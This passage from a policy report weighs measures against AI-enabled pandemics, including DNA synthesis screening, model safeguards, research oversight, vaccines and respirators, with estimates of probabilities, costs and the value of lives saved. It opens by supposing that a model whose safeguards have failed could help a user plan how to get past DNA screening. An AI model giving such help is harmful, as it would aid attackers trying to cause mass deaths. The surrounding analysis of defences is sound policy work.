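One failure can cause another. A model whose safeguards have failed could help its user plan how to get past screening. A single decision can also undermine several measures at once. When a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer enforce its filters, monitoring or access rules, and a government that needs to save money may cut several programmes in one budget.

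The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compared layers of protection to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places, and gave vaccines, masks and hand-washing as an example. It cautioned that this approach was unlikely to be enough on its own because it focuses on preventing accidents. An attacker, unlike an ordinary virus, can deliberately look for the holes.

To avoid assuming independence, a planner can ask what share of the attackers who get past the first measure would be stopped by the second. Anterola and colleagues define the steps of an attack in this way, so that each probability applies only to attackers who have completed the earlier steps, though their own calculations leave out correlation between stages. Comparing measures by this share can change which one is the better choice. Suppose an existing measure stops half of attackers. One addition would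 stop 60% of all attackers but only 20% of those who get past the existing measure, leaving 40% of attackers. Another would stop only 40% of all attackers, but independently of the existing measure, leaving 30%. The second addition would therefore reduce risk more, even though it stops fewer attackers on its own. Dung and Mai similarly recommend prioritizing techniques that fail in different conditions from the others, even if they fail more often.

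### Attackers a measure never meets

Most measures apply to only some of the people and events that could cause a pandemic. If 60% of the total risk comes from people a measure can affect, and the measure cuts that risk by 75%, the total falls by 45%. Even if the measure eliminated that risk, the total would fall by only 60%.

The share of the risk that a measure addresses can change as AI improves. Righetti estimates that, without help from AI, the yearly chance of an attack is 0.35% from biologists with laboratory doctorates, 0.1% from science graduates and 0.05% from other adults. (His combined figure is 1%, twice the sum of these, probably because the medians of skewed estimates don't sum to the median of the total.) On the separate figures, the two less trained groups account for 30% of the risk, so a measure that cut only their risk by 75% would cut the total by about 23%. In his main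 AI scenario, those groups account for about four fifths of the risk, and the same measure would cut the total by about 60%. These percentages cover only lone attackers and very small groups. If such attackers account for half of the risk from all human causes, the measure would reduce that wider risk by half as much in each case.

The main measures differ greatly in what they can reach.

| Source of outbreak | Synthesis screening | Model safeguards | Research oversight | Defences |
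|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices working alone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Skilled insiders | Partly | A little | Partly | Yes |
| States | Hardly | Hardly | Only if they accept it | Yes |
| Laboratory accidents | Hardly | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Nature | No | No | Hardly | Yes |

A state can make its own DNA and run its own AI models. Scientists who cause accidents usually had permission to do the work, so suppliers had no reason to refuse their orders. Natural outbreaks aren't AI-enabled pandemics, but a government that wants to reduce all pandemic deaths has to count them. "Yes" in the table means only that a measure can affect the source, and the effect may be small.

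### Small yearly risks over decades

A yearly risk that sounds tolerable can become large over a lifetime. If the yearly probability *p* stays the same, the chance of at least one epidemic in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey give these results.

| Yearly probability | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% (AI helps, no new safeguards) | 31% | 72% |
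| 0.4% (AI helps, safeguards in force) | 11% | 33% |
| 0.3% (the experts' starting forecast) | 9% | 26% |

The safeguards cut the yearly risk by 68%, but they cut the chance of at least one epidemic in a century by only 54%. The second figure is smaller because a century with three epidemics counts the same as a century with one. Expected deaths should be calculated from the expected number of epidemics, which still falls by 68%, from 1.25 to 0.4 over 100 years.

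To keep the 30-year risk below 5%, a government would have to hold the yearly risk to about 0.17%. The experts put the yearly risk without AI's contribution at 0.3%, so removing that contribution entirely would not be enough.

The yearly risk probably won't stay constant. If it began at 0.4% but doubled after ten years and again after 20, the 30-year total would be about 25%, compared with 11% at a constant 0.4%. Safeguards would have to improve as fast as the threat grew to keep the yearly risk from rising.

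### Safeguards that wear out

A safeguard on a closed model loses much of its value once an equally capable open-weight model appears, which has recently taken about four months. In the survey's influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk a year. If the safeguard worked perfectly for four months and not at all afterwards, it would remove at most about 0.3 points. The actual reduction could be smaller, because an attacker who can wait four months would only start later.

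The gain from a delay also comes only once. If the added risk stayed at 0.95 percentage points a year for 30 years, a single four-month delay would remove about 1% of that risk.

Delay reduces risk more if developers keep improving their models and protect each new one for four months. If the added risk rose by 0.3 points every year, safeguards that always held it four months behind would lower it by 0.1 points in each year of the rise. Delay also prevents more harm if stronger screening and defences are coming. If these were going to remove the added risk two years after a dangerous capability appeared, a four-month delay would shorten the exposed period from 24 months to 20 and prevent a sixth of the harm.

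Screening loses effectiveness more gradually, and CSIS expects fixed lists in particular to miss some future threats from AI. Chan and colleagues describe how ordinary research can also weaken screening, because dangerous matches become harder to tell from harmless ones as scientists add more sequences related to known pathogens to reference databases.

Biological design tools have a similar problem. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later gave the model a modest amount of the missing ability.

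A measure's effect in its first year can be a poor guide to its average effect. If a measure prevented 50% of attacks in its first year and lost a fifth of its remaining effect each year after that, it would prevent only about 22% on average over ten years. Regular updates could stop the decline, but someone would have to keep funding them long after public attention had faded.

### How anyone could know that a measure worked

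If a government adopts the full set of safeguards from the survey and no epidemic follows, that is only weak evidence that the policy worked. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 99.6% if the yearly risk is 0.4%, and 98.75% if it is still 1.25%, so each such year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower risk by only 1.0086. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally likely would be only 56% sure of the lower one after 30 years without an epidemic. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 350 years.

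Even if the policy works and the risk is 0.4% a year, the chance of no epidemic in 350 years is only about 25%. A more practical test would allow for some epidemics. For a useless policy to have at most a 5% chance of passing and a good one at least an 80% chance, the test would have to run for about 730 years. The policy would pass if there were four or fewer epidemics in that time. The expected number is about nine if the policy is useless and three if it works.

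One epidemic would be much stronger evidence than one quiet year, because an epidemic is about three times as likely at an annual risk of 1.25% as at 0.4%. It would offset the evidence from about 130 quiet years. Someone who had thought the two risks equally likely would still be only 76% sure after one epidemic that the policy had achieved nothing. Investigators would also have to establish that people had caused the outbreak. All these calculations assume that nothing else changes for centuries, so waiting will not settle whether the policy worked.

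The same test would take less time with more common events. If there were two serious attempts a year and the policy prevented 68% of them, it would take about five years. But attempts are hard to count because public records miss many plots. One reason, Righetti notes, is that American state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves. Better reporting could even make a successful policy look like a failure if recorded attempts rose while actual attempts fell.

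Researchers can instead measure the parts of the calculation separately.

| Part | What to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of orders and AI use that is subject to checks | Attackers may choose the rest |
| Detection | Share of unannounced test orders refused; time testers need to defeat a model's safeguards | Testers may be more or less skilled than attackers |
| Displacement | Share of refused testers who succeed elsewhere | Real attackers may persist for longer |
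| Shared failure | Share of testers who pass one check and then another | Needs suppliers and AI developers to cooperate |
| Decay | Results of the same test every few months | An old test may miss new methods |

*Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* (2025), cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, compared screening tools on a common set of sequences. But few tests follow the same person through several safeguards, and only such tests would reveal shared failures. If two checks each stop half of 100 testers and work independently, about 25 testers should get past both. If 40 did, the second check would be adding little, because it would have stopped only 10 of the 50 who passed the first.

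These measurements can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that AI models quickly reach top scores on public tests, and it remains uncertain how well those tests reflect real risk. Chan and colleagues add that a lower score doesn't prove that a developer has removed a dangerous ability, and that models can solve some sequence-based tests with simple statistical shortcuts. They also cite a test in which a language model's refusals poorly predicted how risky its protein sequences were. A company that knows which test the regulator uses may improve its score without reducing the risk.

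Change over time is also hard to track. The Federation of American Scientists reported experts' concern that biological data are uncertain and vary between places and environments, which makes it difficult to set a credible baseline. Without one, a regulator can't tell whether a better result comes from the safeguard or from a difference in how the test was run.

Turning test results into a yearly probability still takes judgement. Anterola and colleagues tried to set numerical risk limits for hacking and biology. They had estimates of worldwide losses from hacking to start from, though many of their other inputs were guesses. They concluded that the evidence on biology was too thin to support a number. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who did convert possible results of a repeated laboratory trial into outbreak risks, but nobody has been able to check that conversion.

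Tests are better at showing that a measure can't be working as well as claimed. If suppliers refuse only 40% of realistic test orders, screening can't stop more than about 40% of attackers who place one order each, whatever the yearly risk is. Screening could prevent a larger share of attacks only by deterring people from trying, so anyone who claims a larger effect needs evidence of deterrence.

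## Comparing what different measures buy

A government that can't afford every measure may have to choose between screening, which makes an attack less likely, and vaccine factories, which make an outbreak less deadly. Researchers have estimated these two effects in different units and for outbreaks of different sizes. They have not estimated the effects of several other measures. The options also include older measures, namely oversight of hazardous research, laboratory safety and the international ban on biological weapons.

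### Oversight of hazardous research

Some scientists deliberately make pathogens more dangerous to learn how they might evolve in nature. The results may help with vaccines, but the altered pathogen could escape, or an attacker could copy the published work, perhaps with AI's help. Few countries have rules specifically for such research, according to Williams, Lewis and colleagues in *Biosafety and Biosecurity*.

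The United States is an exception. In 2024 it adopted a policy that required researchers at federally funded institutions to assess the risks and benefits of certain experiments and plan how to limit the risks. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed the White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). He gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

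According to Mondaq's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, he also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. The agencies had to suspend such work at home until the new policy was ready. PolicyRisk's *Crackdown* adds that grant recipients who broke the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years.

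The replacement took more than 14 months, and ASPR gives its approval date as 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways the policy defines, and restricts some foreign research. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) says that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new ones focus on what the research could lead to. The new approach should cover work on an agent that nobody thought to list, including one designed with AI, but researchers may find it harder to tell in advance which projects are acceptable. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy doesn't ban the use of AI in hazardous biology.

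An older estimate gives a rough ceiling for what such a ban could achieve. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) starts from a 2015 assessment by Gryphon Scientific. That assessment put the yearly chance that an accident in American research on potential pandemic pathogens causes a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. The paper doubles this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplies it by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research happens in the United States, which gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. If the ban ended all the American research and none of it moved abroad, it would remove a quarter of that risk, or 0.004 to 0.2 percentage points. If the research moved to less careful laboratories, the risk could rise.

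### Laboratory safety

Laboratory accidents have caused outbreaks. The last nine cases of SARS, in 2004, came from a laboratory. Researchers who searched news stories, books and journals found 71 accidental or deliberate exposures to pathogens between 1975 and 2016, about 1.7 a year. Williams, Lewis and colleagues think the true number is much higher, because laboratories have reasons to hide accidents and some infections cause no symptoms.

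The number of laboratories built for the most dangerous pathogens has grown from a few in the 1980s to about 69 in 2022, including some still under construction. According to a 2021 index, only six of the 26 countries that host them had rules for research on especially dangerous pathogens or other research that could be misused.

The usual proposals are to register these laboratories, train their staff and require them to report accidents and near misses. Staff need to be able to report a mistake without losing their jobs. Monitoring can also find accidents that nobody reports. In 2022, Dutch wastewater testing revealed that a laboratory worker without symptoms was shedding poliovirus.

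Williams, Lewis and colleagues find no data on which of these steps work best or give the best value. Most recommendations rest on expert opinion or on experience in aviation and nuclear power. Better reporting would help fill that gap, though it would make the accident rate appear to rise at first.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has about 185 member states but no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Inspection is difficult because a vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use much of the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

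In 2022 the member states set up a working group on compliance and verification, among other subjects, but by the autumn of 2025 it had not agreed on a system. That September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty with an AI verification system. AI might help inspectors compare trade records, satellite images and scientific papers, but only governments can grant them the right to enter a suspicious building.

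Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that in 2017 the treaty's support unit had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the equivalent body for chemical weapons had more than 450 posts and a budget of about $77 million. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected 0.15 state attacks with at least 100,000 deaths by 2050, or about 0.54% a year. If a new inspectorate with the same $77 million budget prevented one in ten of these attacks, it would lower the annual risk by about 0.05 percentage points. It would cost about $1.4 million per death averted if each attack killed 100,000 people, and about $57,000 if each killed 2.5 million. The one-in-ten figure is only an illustration, since nobody has tested an inspection system for biological weapons on this scale.

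### What the defences cost

The best-studied defence is spare capacity to make vaccines. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) analyses a programme that would let the world vaccinate 70% of its population against a new virus within six months. The programme would cost $60 billion upfront and $5 billion a year afterwards, with an expected net gain of more than $500 billion in present value. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues) puts the cost at $4,000 per year of life saved, counting only the benefit from fewer deaths. The factories need not stand idle between pandemics. In 2022 Germany contracted with five manufacturers to maintain production lines that they could activate quickly.

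Respirators are far cheaper. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, by then head of biosecurity at the funder Open Philanthropy, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in 2025 that reusable rubber masks could soon cost $5 to $10 each and last 20 years in storage. At $10 each, masks for every American would cost 50 cents per person a year, or about $170 million a year in total. Esvelt's more comfortable powered respirators could cost up to 30 times as much per person. Snyder-Beattie admits that the cheaper masks make conversation harder and collect condensation, so people may not wear them all day.

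Health systems that meet basic international standards would help against every kind of outbreak. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a World Bank estimate that bringing all countries up to these standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years and prevent at least 20% of pandemics.

### The measures side by side

An empty cell means that no usable estimate exists.

| Measure | What it changes | Size of effect | Yearly cost | Outside its reach | How long it lasts | Evidence |
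|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | Probability | 0.85 points, jointly with model safeguards (2025 survey) | | States; attackers who don't order DNA | While software keeps up with new threats | Supplier tests; expert opinion |
| Safeguards on closed models | Probability | The same joint 0.85 points | | States; users of open models | About four months per model | Jailbreak tests; expert opinion |
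| Limits on open models and design tools | Probability and deaths | | | Models people already have | Until someone releases an unrestricted equivalent | Experiments with small models |
| Research oversight | Probability | At most 0.004 to 0.2 points for the American ban (from Millett and Snyder-Beattie) | | Most attackers; research without federal funding | While the rules stand | Rough estimates from 2015 |
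| Laboratory safety | Probability | | | Attackers outside laboratories | While training and inspection continue | Accident reports |
| Treaty verification | Probability | | $77 million, if like the chemical weapons body in 2017 | Lone attackers; non-members | While states cooperate | Very little |
| Outbreak detection | Deaths | 22 to 26 days' earlier warning (Reddy and colleagues) | $360 million in the US, 2020 to 2025 | Outbreaks that start away from monitored sites | While funding lasts | Simulations; pilot networks |
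| Basic health systems | Both | At least 20% of pandemics (World Bank) | $1.9 to $3.4 billion at first | Agents designed to defeat treatment | While countries maintain them | An assumption more than a measurement |
| Protective equipment | Deaths | 11% fewer symptomatic infections, with surgical masks (Bangladesh trial) | $170 million for all Americans | People who don't wear it | 20 years in storage | A large trial of simpler masks |
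| Air cleaning | Deaths | 30% to 75% less airborne spread (Founders Pledge) | $10,000 to $20,000 per 100 square metres, 2022 prices | Close contact; places without lamps | While owners maintain it | Laboratory tests; little from ordinary buildings |
| Rapid vaccines | Deaths | 8.3 million fewer Covid deaths (Barnsley and colleagues) | $5 billion, after $60 billion | The first months; agents that vaccines don't stop | While factories stay ready | Models based on Covid |

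Neither companies nor their regulators have published a total cost for screening or model safeguards, the two measures most specific to AI-enabled pandemics. The direct cost may be modest, since suppliers already have the software and developers already run filters. Much of the burden may fall on scientists who have to wait for an order or can't get an answer from a model.

The effects are hard to compare even when they are in the same unit. The survey's 0.85-point reduction is in the risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, while Gryphon's estimate is for a global pandemic that could kill millions. The tournament's superforecasters expected 0.68 laboratory escapes with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, or about 2.4% a year. A safety programme that halved that risk would remove 1.2 points, more than the survey's whole package of safeguards, but it might save far fewer lives because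 most of those outbreaks could be small.

### Natural pandemics and the choice of unit

The value of a defence depends heavily on how many people natural pandemics kill. Madhav and colleagues estimate 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory pandemics and another 26,000 from diseases such as Ebola. They put the chance of another pandemic as deadly as Covid at 2% to 3% a year. They regard their total as a lower bound because it leaves out several kinds of disease, as well as attacks and laboratory accidents.

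Other estimates are lower. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan put the expected losses from pandemics at $712 billion a year, of which $519 billion comes from deaths. They count each death as a loss of $1.3 million, which implies about 400,000 deaths a year, a sixth of Madhav and colleagues' estimate. An estimate for influenza alone, based on epidemics since 1700, is 720,000 deaths a year. The estimates differ partly because Madhav and colleagues simulate outbreaks in a world with modern air travel, while the lower figures are based more on the historical record.

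Suppose a government can either halve the risk that AI adds or cut deaths in all pandemics by 20%. In Righetti's central estimate, AI raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% and expected deaths per year from 2,000 to 14,000. Basic health systems could achieve the 20% cut, if the World Bank's estimate is right. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost of these systems at $250 billion over a century, or $2.5 billion a year.

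| Unit | Halve AI's added risk | Cut all pandemic deaths by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Relative cut | 43% of the yearly probability | 20% of deaths |
| Points of yearly probability | 0.43 | 0 |
| Deaths averted a year, AI-enabled and other lone attacks | 6,000 | 2,800 |
| Deaths averted a year, all pandemics | 6,000 | About 500,000 |
| Cost per death averted | | About $5,000 |

Prevention does better in the first three rows, but the defence averts more than 80 times as many deaths when natural pandemics are included. A security agency responsible only for attacks could therefore sensibly prefer prevention, while a finance ministry that weighs all deaths equally would prefer the defence. Prevention would still be at least as cost-effective as the defence, which costs $5,000 per death averted, if it cost no more than $30 million a year.

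The gap shrinks under other assumptions. If natural pandemics kill 400,000 people a year, the defence averts about 80,000 of them. If AI adds an average of about 50,000 expected deaths a year, as Righetti's skewed estimates may imply, halving the added risk averts 25,000. The defence then averts about three times as many deaths.

Prevention could even be the better choice for someone who expects engineered pandemics to be much worse. The specialists in the 2022 tournament gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, which implies about 310,000 expected deaths a year. If AI were responsible for all of that risk, halving it would avert about 155,000 expected deaths a year. The defence might do little against such an agent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that basic health systems would reduce extinction-level risks by only 1%, because an attacker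 would design the agent to defeat them.

Their published cost-effectiveness figures vary hugely under the same assumptions. The $250 billion buys a year of life for $25 million to $250 million if it prevents only small incidents, and for $250,000 to $2.5 million if it prevents attacks that kill tens of thousands. If it prevents extinction, the cost falls to between about 12 cents and $1,600, because they count all the future generations that would otherwise never live. These figures don't show which measure works best, since they all assume the same programme and an effect chosen in advance.

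The calculation also leaves out natural pandemics. Including them at 2.5 million deaths a year, and keeping the assumption that each death means 50 lost years of life, lowers the cost per year of life saved to about $100. At 400,000 deaths a year, the cost is about $625. Both are well below the $4,000 for vaccine factories. But the vaccine study modelled how extra production would speed up vaccination, whereas the 20% effect for health systems is an assumption. If the true effect were 3%, health systems would no longer be cheaper at the lower death toll.

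In a reply to freedomandutility (2023), *Papers on the cost effectiveness / ROI of pandemic preparedness interventions?*, a commenter makes a similar claim about work to stop diseases passing from animals to people. The commenter interprets a 2022 paper by Bernstein and others as showing that this work saves lives for about as little money as the best charities do, but warns that the two calculations may not be equally rigorous.

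### What governance costs

A measure can also cause deaths if it slows useful research. Barnsley and colleagues' estimate implies that each month earlier that Covid vaccines arrived would have prevented about 1.2 million deaths. If a pandemic that bad has a 2% to 3% chance of happening each year, rules that would delay the vaccine by a month would cause 24,000 to 36,000 expected deaths a year. A delay of five to eight days would cause as many expected deaths as halving AI's added risk would prevent, which is 6,000 a year. A government could avoid some of these deaths by suspending the rules in an emergency, but scientists would still lack the research that the rules had already prevented.

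In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI supports stronger protection against misuse but warns that the 2025 order threatens research needed for pandemic preparedness. The order's ban on funding work in countries without "adequate" oversight could be especially broad, because few countries have the kind of oversight the United States had already adopted.

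The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* raises a similar concern about AI. The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved roughly every nine years from 1950 to 2012. AI could help to reverse that decline, so a filter that blocks legitimate biologists, or a rule that denies them a design tool, may delay treatments for ordinary diseases. Biosecurity programmes do not count the patients who miss out on those treatments. The report recommends rules that target particular weaknesses, but it also proposes federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, which would add paperwork for many harmless users.

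Institutions also pay for compliance, whether or not a rule reduces risk. American universities had already prepared for the 2024 research policy when the president ordered officials to replace it. The replacement has its own reviews and enforcement, according to the CITI Program, which trains research staff. Frequent changes are expensive, and the threat of losing grants for years may make institutions refuse safe projects that resemble forbidden ones.

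### One measure or several

Each extra dollar spent on a measure usually achieves less than the one before, so the best use of the next dollar depends on what the government has already bought. Suppose the first $100 million spent on one measure averts 1,000 deaths, the second 500 and the third 250. For another measure, the figures are 700, 350 and 175. A government with $100 million should spend it all on the first measure. With $300 million, it would avert 1,750 deaths by spending everything on the first measure, but 2,200 by spending $200 million on the first and $100 million on the second.

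Glennerster, Che and colleagues show the same effect in vaccine development. In August 2020, each of the four Covid vaccines with the best individual prospects had a 29% chance of success. Funding two of them gave a 48% chance of having a vaccine, three gave 58% and all four gave 63%. Three of the four used the same technology, so they were likely to fail together. Replacing one of those three with an mRNA vaccine raised the chance to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 22% chance on its own.

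A measure against pandemics may add less if it shares a weakness with one already in place. A government that already requires filters on chatbots may gain more from respirators than from a second filter, even if the filter looks better when each is judged alone.

Uncertainty about which measure is best doesn't by itself justify a mix. If one measure averts the most expected deaths per dollar at every level of spending, a funder who cares only about expected deaths should put the whole budget into it. A mix is better when returns fall as spending rises, or when a small investment can show whether a larger one is worthwhile. Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend more research before governments commit large sums on the basis of such unreliable estimates. Test orders to DNA suppliers and another laboratory trial of AI would cost little compared with a $60 billion vaccine programme, and could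 change how much a government should spend on prevention.

Some measures give increasing returns at first. Screening, for instance, adds the most benefit when the last suppliers join. Half the money needed for full coverage might therefore buy much less than half the benefit, and a government that can't afford full coverage might save more lives by spending that money on respirators.

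## What a small reduction is worth

Two officials could agree that safeguards lower the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic by 0.85 percentage points, the figure from the 2025 expert survey, but one might value that reduction at $7 billion a year and the other at $300 billion. They may expect different numbers of deaths or put a different dollar value on preventing each death. The gap can become far wider if either of them also counts the future generations that human extinction would prevent.

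### The value of a statistical life

Governments already price small reductions in risk when they decide whether to pay for a safer road. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $875 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $8.75 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life, a misleading name because nobody is pricing a particular person's life.

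*How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* (Shulman and Thornley, 2023) describes two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or infer it from what they buy and which jobs they take. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

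Righetti estimates that AI could add 12,000 expected deaths a year through lone attackers, at a cost of about $100 billion. He valued each death at $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, and rounded the total down. At $7 million a death the loss would be $84 billion, and at $16.5 million it would be $198 billion. He also notes that OpenAI's safety framework defines "severe harm" as $100 billion, so whether the same deaths count as severe harm could depend on the value used. None of these totals includes illness or economic damage.

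The same method can put a price on the survey's 0.85 points. The table uses $8.75 million a death and four possible death tolls.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Expected deaths averted a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (the survey's minimum) | 850 | $7.4 billion |
| 400,000 | 3,400 | $30 billion |
| 2.5 million (Righetti's central value) | About 21,000 | $186 billion |
| 4.5 million | About 38,000 | $335 billion |

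Every row except the first combines two studies with different definitions. Unlike the survey, Righetti's average includes smaller epidemics and leaves out accidents. Using the survey's higher threshold should raise the average, but including accidents could lower it if they are less deadly than attacks. The $186 billion therefore indicates the scale of the benefit but isn't an estimate of what the safeguards are worth.

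The table also applies the American value of a statistical life to deaths worldwide. The value is lower in poorer countries because people with less money can pay less to avoid a risk. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan used $1.3 million a death for the whole world, which would reduce the $186 billion to $28 billion. An American agency might count only Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population. If the deaths were spread evenly, the benefit to Americans would be about $7.4 billion at the American value, even with an average toll of 2.5 million.

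On any of these figures, the survey's safeguards would be worthwhile even if they cost several billion dollars a year. This assumes that the 0.85-point reduction is correct. If the true reduction were a tenth of that, every value in the table would also be a tenth as large.

### Why the average epidemic is worse than the typical one

Most of the difference between the rows comes from a few very large epidemics. Suppose ten epidemics are equally likely, and nine would kill 100,000 people each while the tenth would kill 24.1 million. The median toll is 100,000, but the mean is 2.5 million. Expected deaths depend on the mean, because each death in the largest epidemic counts as much as any other. A government that used the median would value prevention at a twenty-fifth of its worth.

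Deaths from real epidemics are similarly concentrated in a few large ones, which is why Righetti's historical averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million deaths when epidemics that kill more than 100 million people are excluded. A reader who thinks no attacker could cause an epidemic that large can use the second row of the table, or a slightly lower figure.

Some researchers describe such unequal harms with a power law:

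*share of attacks that kill more than x people = x⁻ᵃ*

Very large attacks are more common when the exponent *a* is smaller. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an exponent of 0.5 for biological and chemical terrorism, taken from earlier research. At that value, an attack ten times as deadly is about a third as likely, so each tenfold range of death tolls adds about three times as many expected deaths as the range below it. If this pattern held up to the world's population, attacks that killed more than 800 million people would account for about two thirds of all expected deaths.

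This is a reason to concentrate on the worst attacks, but also to distrust the total, since most of it comes from events far larger than any on record. Small attacks, such as the contamination of restaurant food, are weak evidence of how easily someone could start a pandemic. Righetti reports that forecasters, particularly the specialists, considered human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths far less likely than the history of natural epidemics would suggest. He suggests this may be because such a virus is much harder to design on purpose.

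### The case from extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a catastrophe that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second is slightly worse if only the present generation counts, but far worse if all generations count equally, because survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?* describes how this comparison has driven published calculations about asteroids, climate change and pandemics.

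Millett and Snyder-Beattie made the best-known calculation for biological risks. They worked out the cost of each year of life saved:

*cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)*

*C* is the cost of the programme, $250 billion for a century of basic health systems. *N* is the expected number of extinctions in that century without the programme. They set *R*, the share of those extinctions that the programme prevents, at 1%. *L* is the number of life-years that extinction would destroy. They assumed a population of 10 billion for another 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted, and rounded the result to 10¹⁶.

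Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in three ways. The first was an informal survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes in Oxford, where the median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would end humanity by 2100 and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. The attendees were probably more worried than most people, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the answers "highly subjective and unreliable".

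Their second method started from the 0.016% to 0.8% yearly chance that hazardous research causes a pandemic. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity or permanently destroy civilisation, a figure they admit is "somewhat arbitrary".

For the third, they extended the power law to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. With one attack a year, the annual chance of one that deadly would be about 0.0014%, and they assumed that a tenth of such attacks would lead to extinction. They did the same for wars, using an exponent of 0.41, one new war every two years, and biological weapons responsible for a tenth of the worst wars.

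| Method | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey | 0.05% to 2% | 12.5 cents to $5 |
| Hazardous research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 |
| Power laws | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 |

At the survey's 2%, for example, the programme has a one in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction. One five-thousandth of 10¹⁶ life-years is 2 trillion, so a $250 billion programme costs about 12 cents per life-year.

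Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed the 1% reduction, and nothing in the three methods supports it. They chose the figure to be cautious, but they didn't model how a clinic or a laboratory network would stop an agent designed to defeat medical treatment. If the true figure were 0.01%, every cost in the table would be 100 times higher, ranging from $12.50 to $160,000. The top of that range is close to the $250,000 they calculated for preventing attacks that kill tens of thousands of people. Their conclusion that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times as cost-effective as ordinary biosecurity would then fail on their most cautious estimate.

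They reply that the programme's price doesn't affect this comparison, because a cheaper programme with similar effects would save every kind of life-year more cheaply. That is true, but the comparison still depends on the ratio between two assumed effects, 20% for ordinary attacks and 1% for extinction.

### Paying only for people alive now

Many voters and officials don't accept that benefits to unborn generations should determine a budget. Millett and Snyder-Beattie repeated their calculation with a discount rate, which gives benefits less value the later they arrive and so removes nearly all the value of the distant future. With the survey's estimates, saving a life-year then costs between $770 and $52,000, less than the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for health care. With the other two methods, it costs between $110,000 and $16 million.

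The dispute over the probability of extinction matters much more here. If the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were right that an engineered pathogen has a 0.01% chance of ending humanity, the cost would be about $25 per life-year without discounting, which is still low. With discounting, it would be about $150,000 to $260,000 at their estimate and about $1,500 to $2,600 at the specialists' 1%. The discounted cost would therefore fail the health-care test at the superforecasters' estimate but pass it easily at the specialists'.

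Shulman and Thornley think the ordinary cost-benefit test is enough to justify much more spending. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, with measures such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and wastewater monitoring. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

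The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so such a catastrophe would give each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this sum at 7% a year for ten years, as if every benefit came at the end of that period, and get $646 billion. About 79% of the benefit, or $510 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

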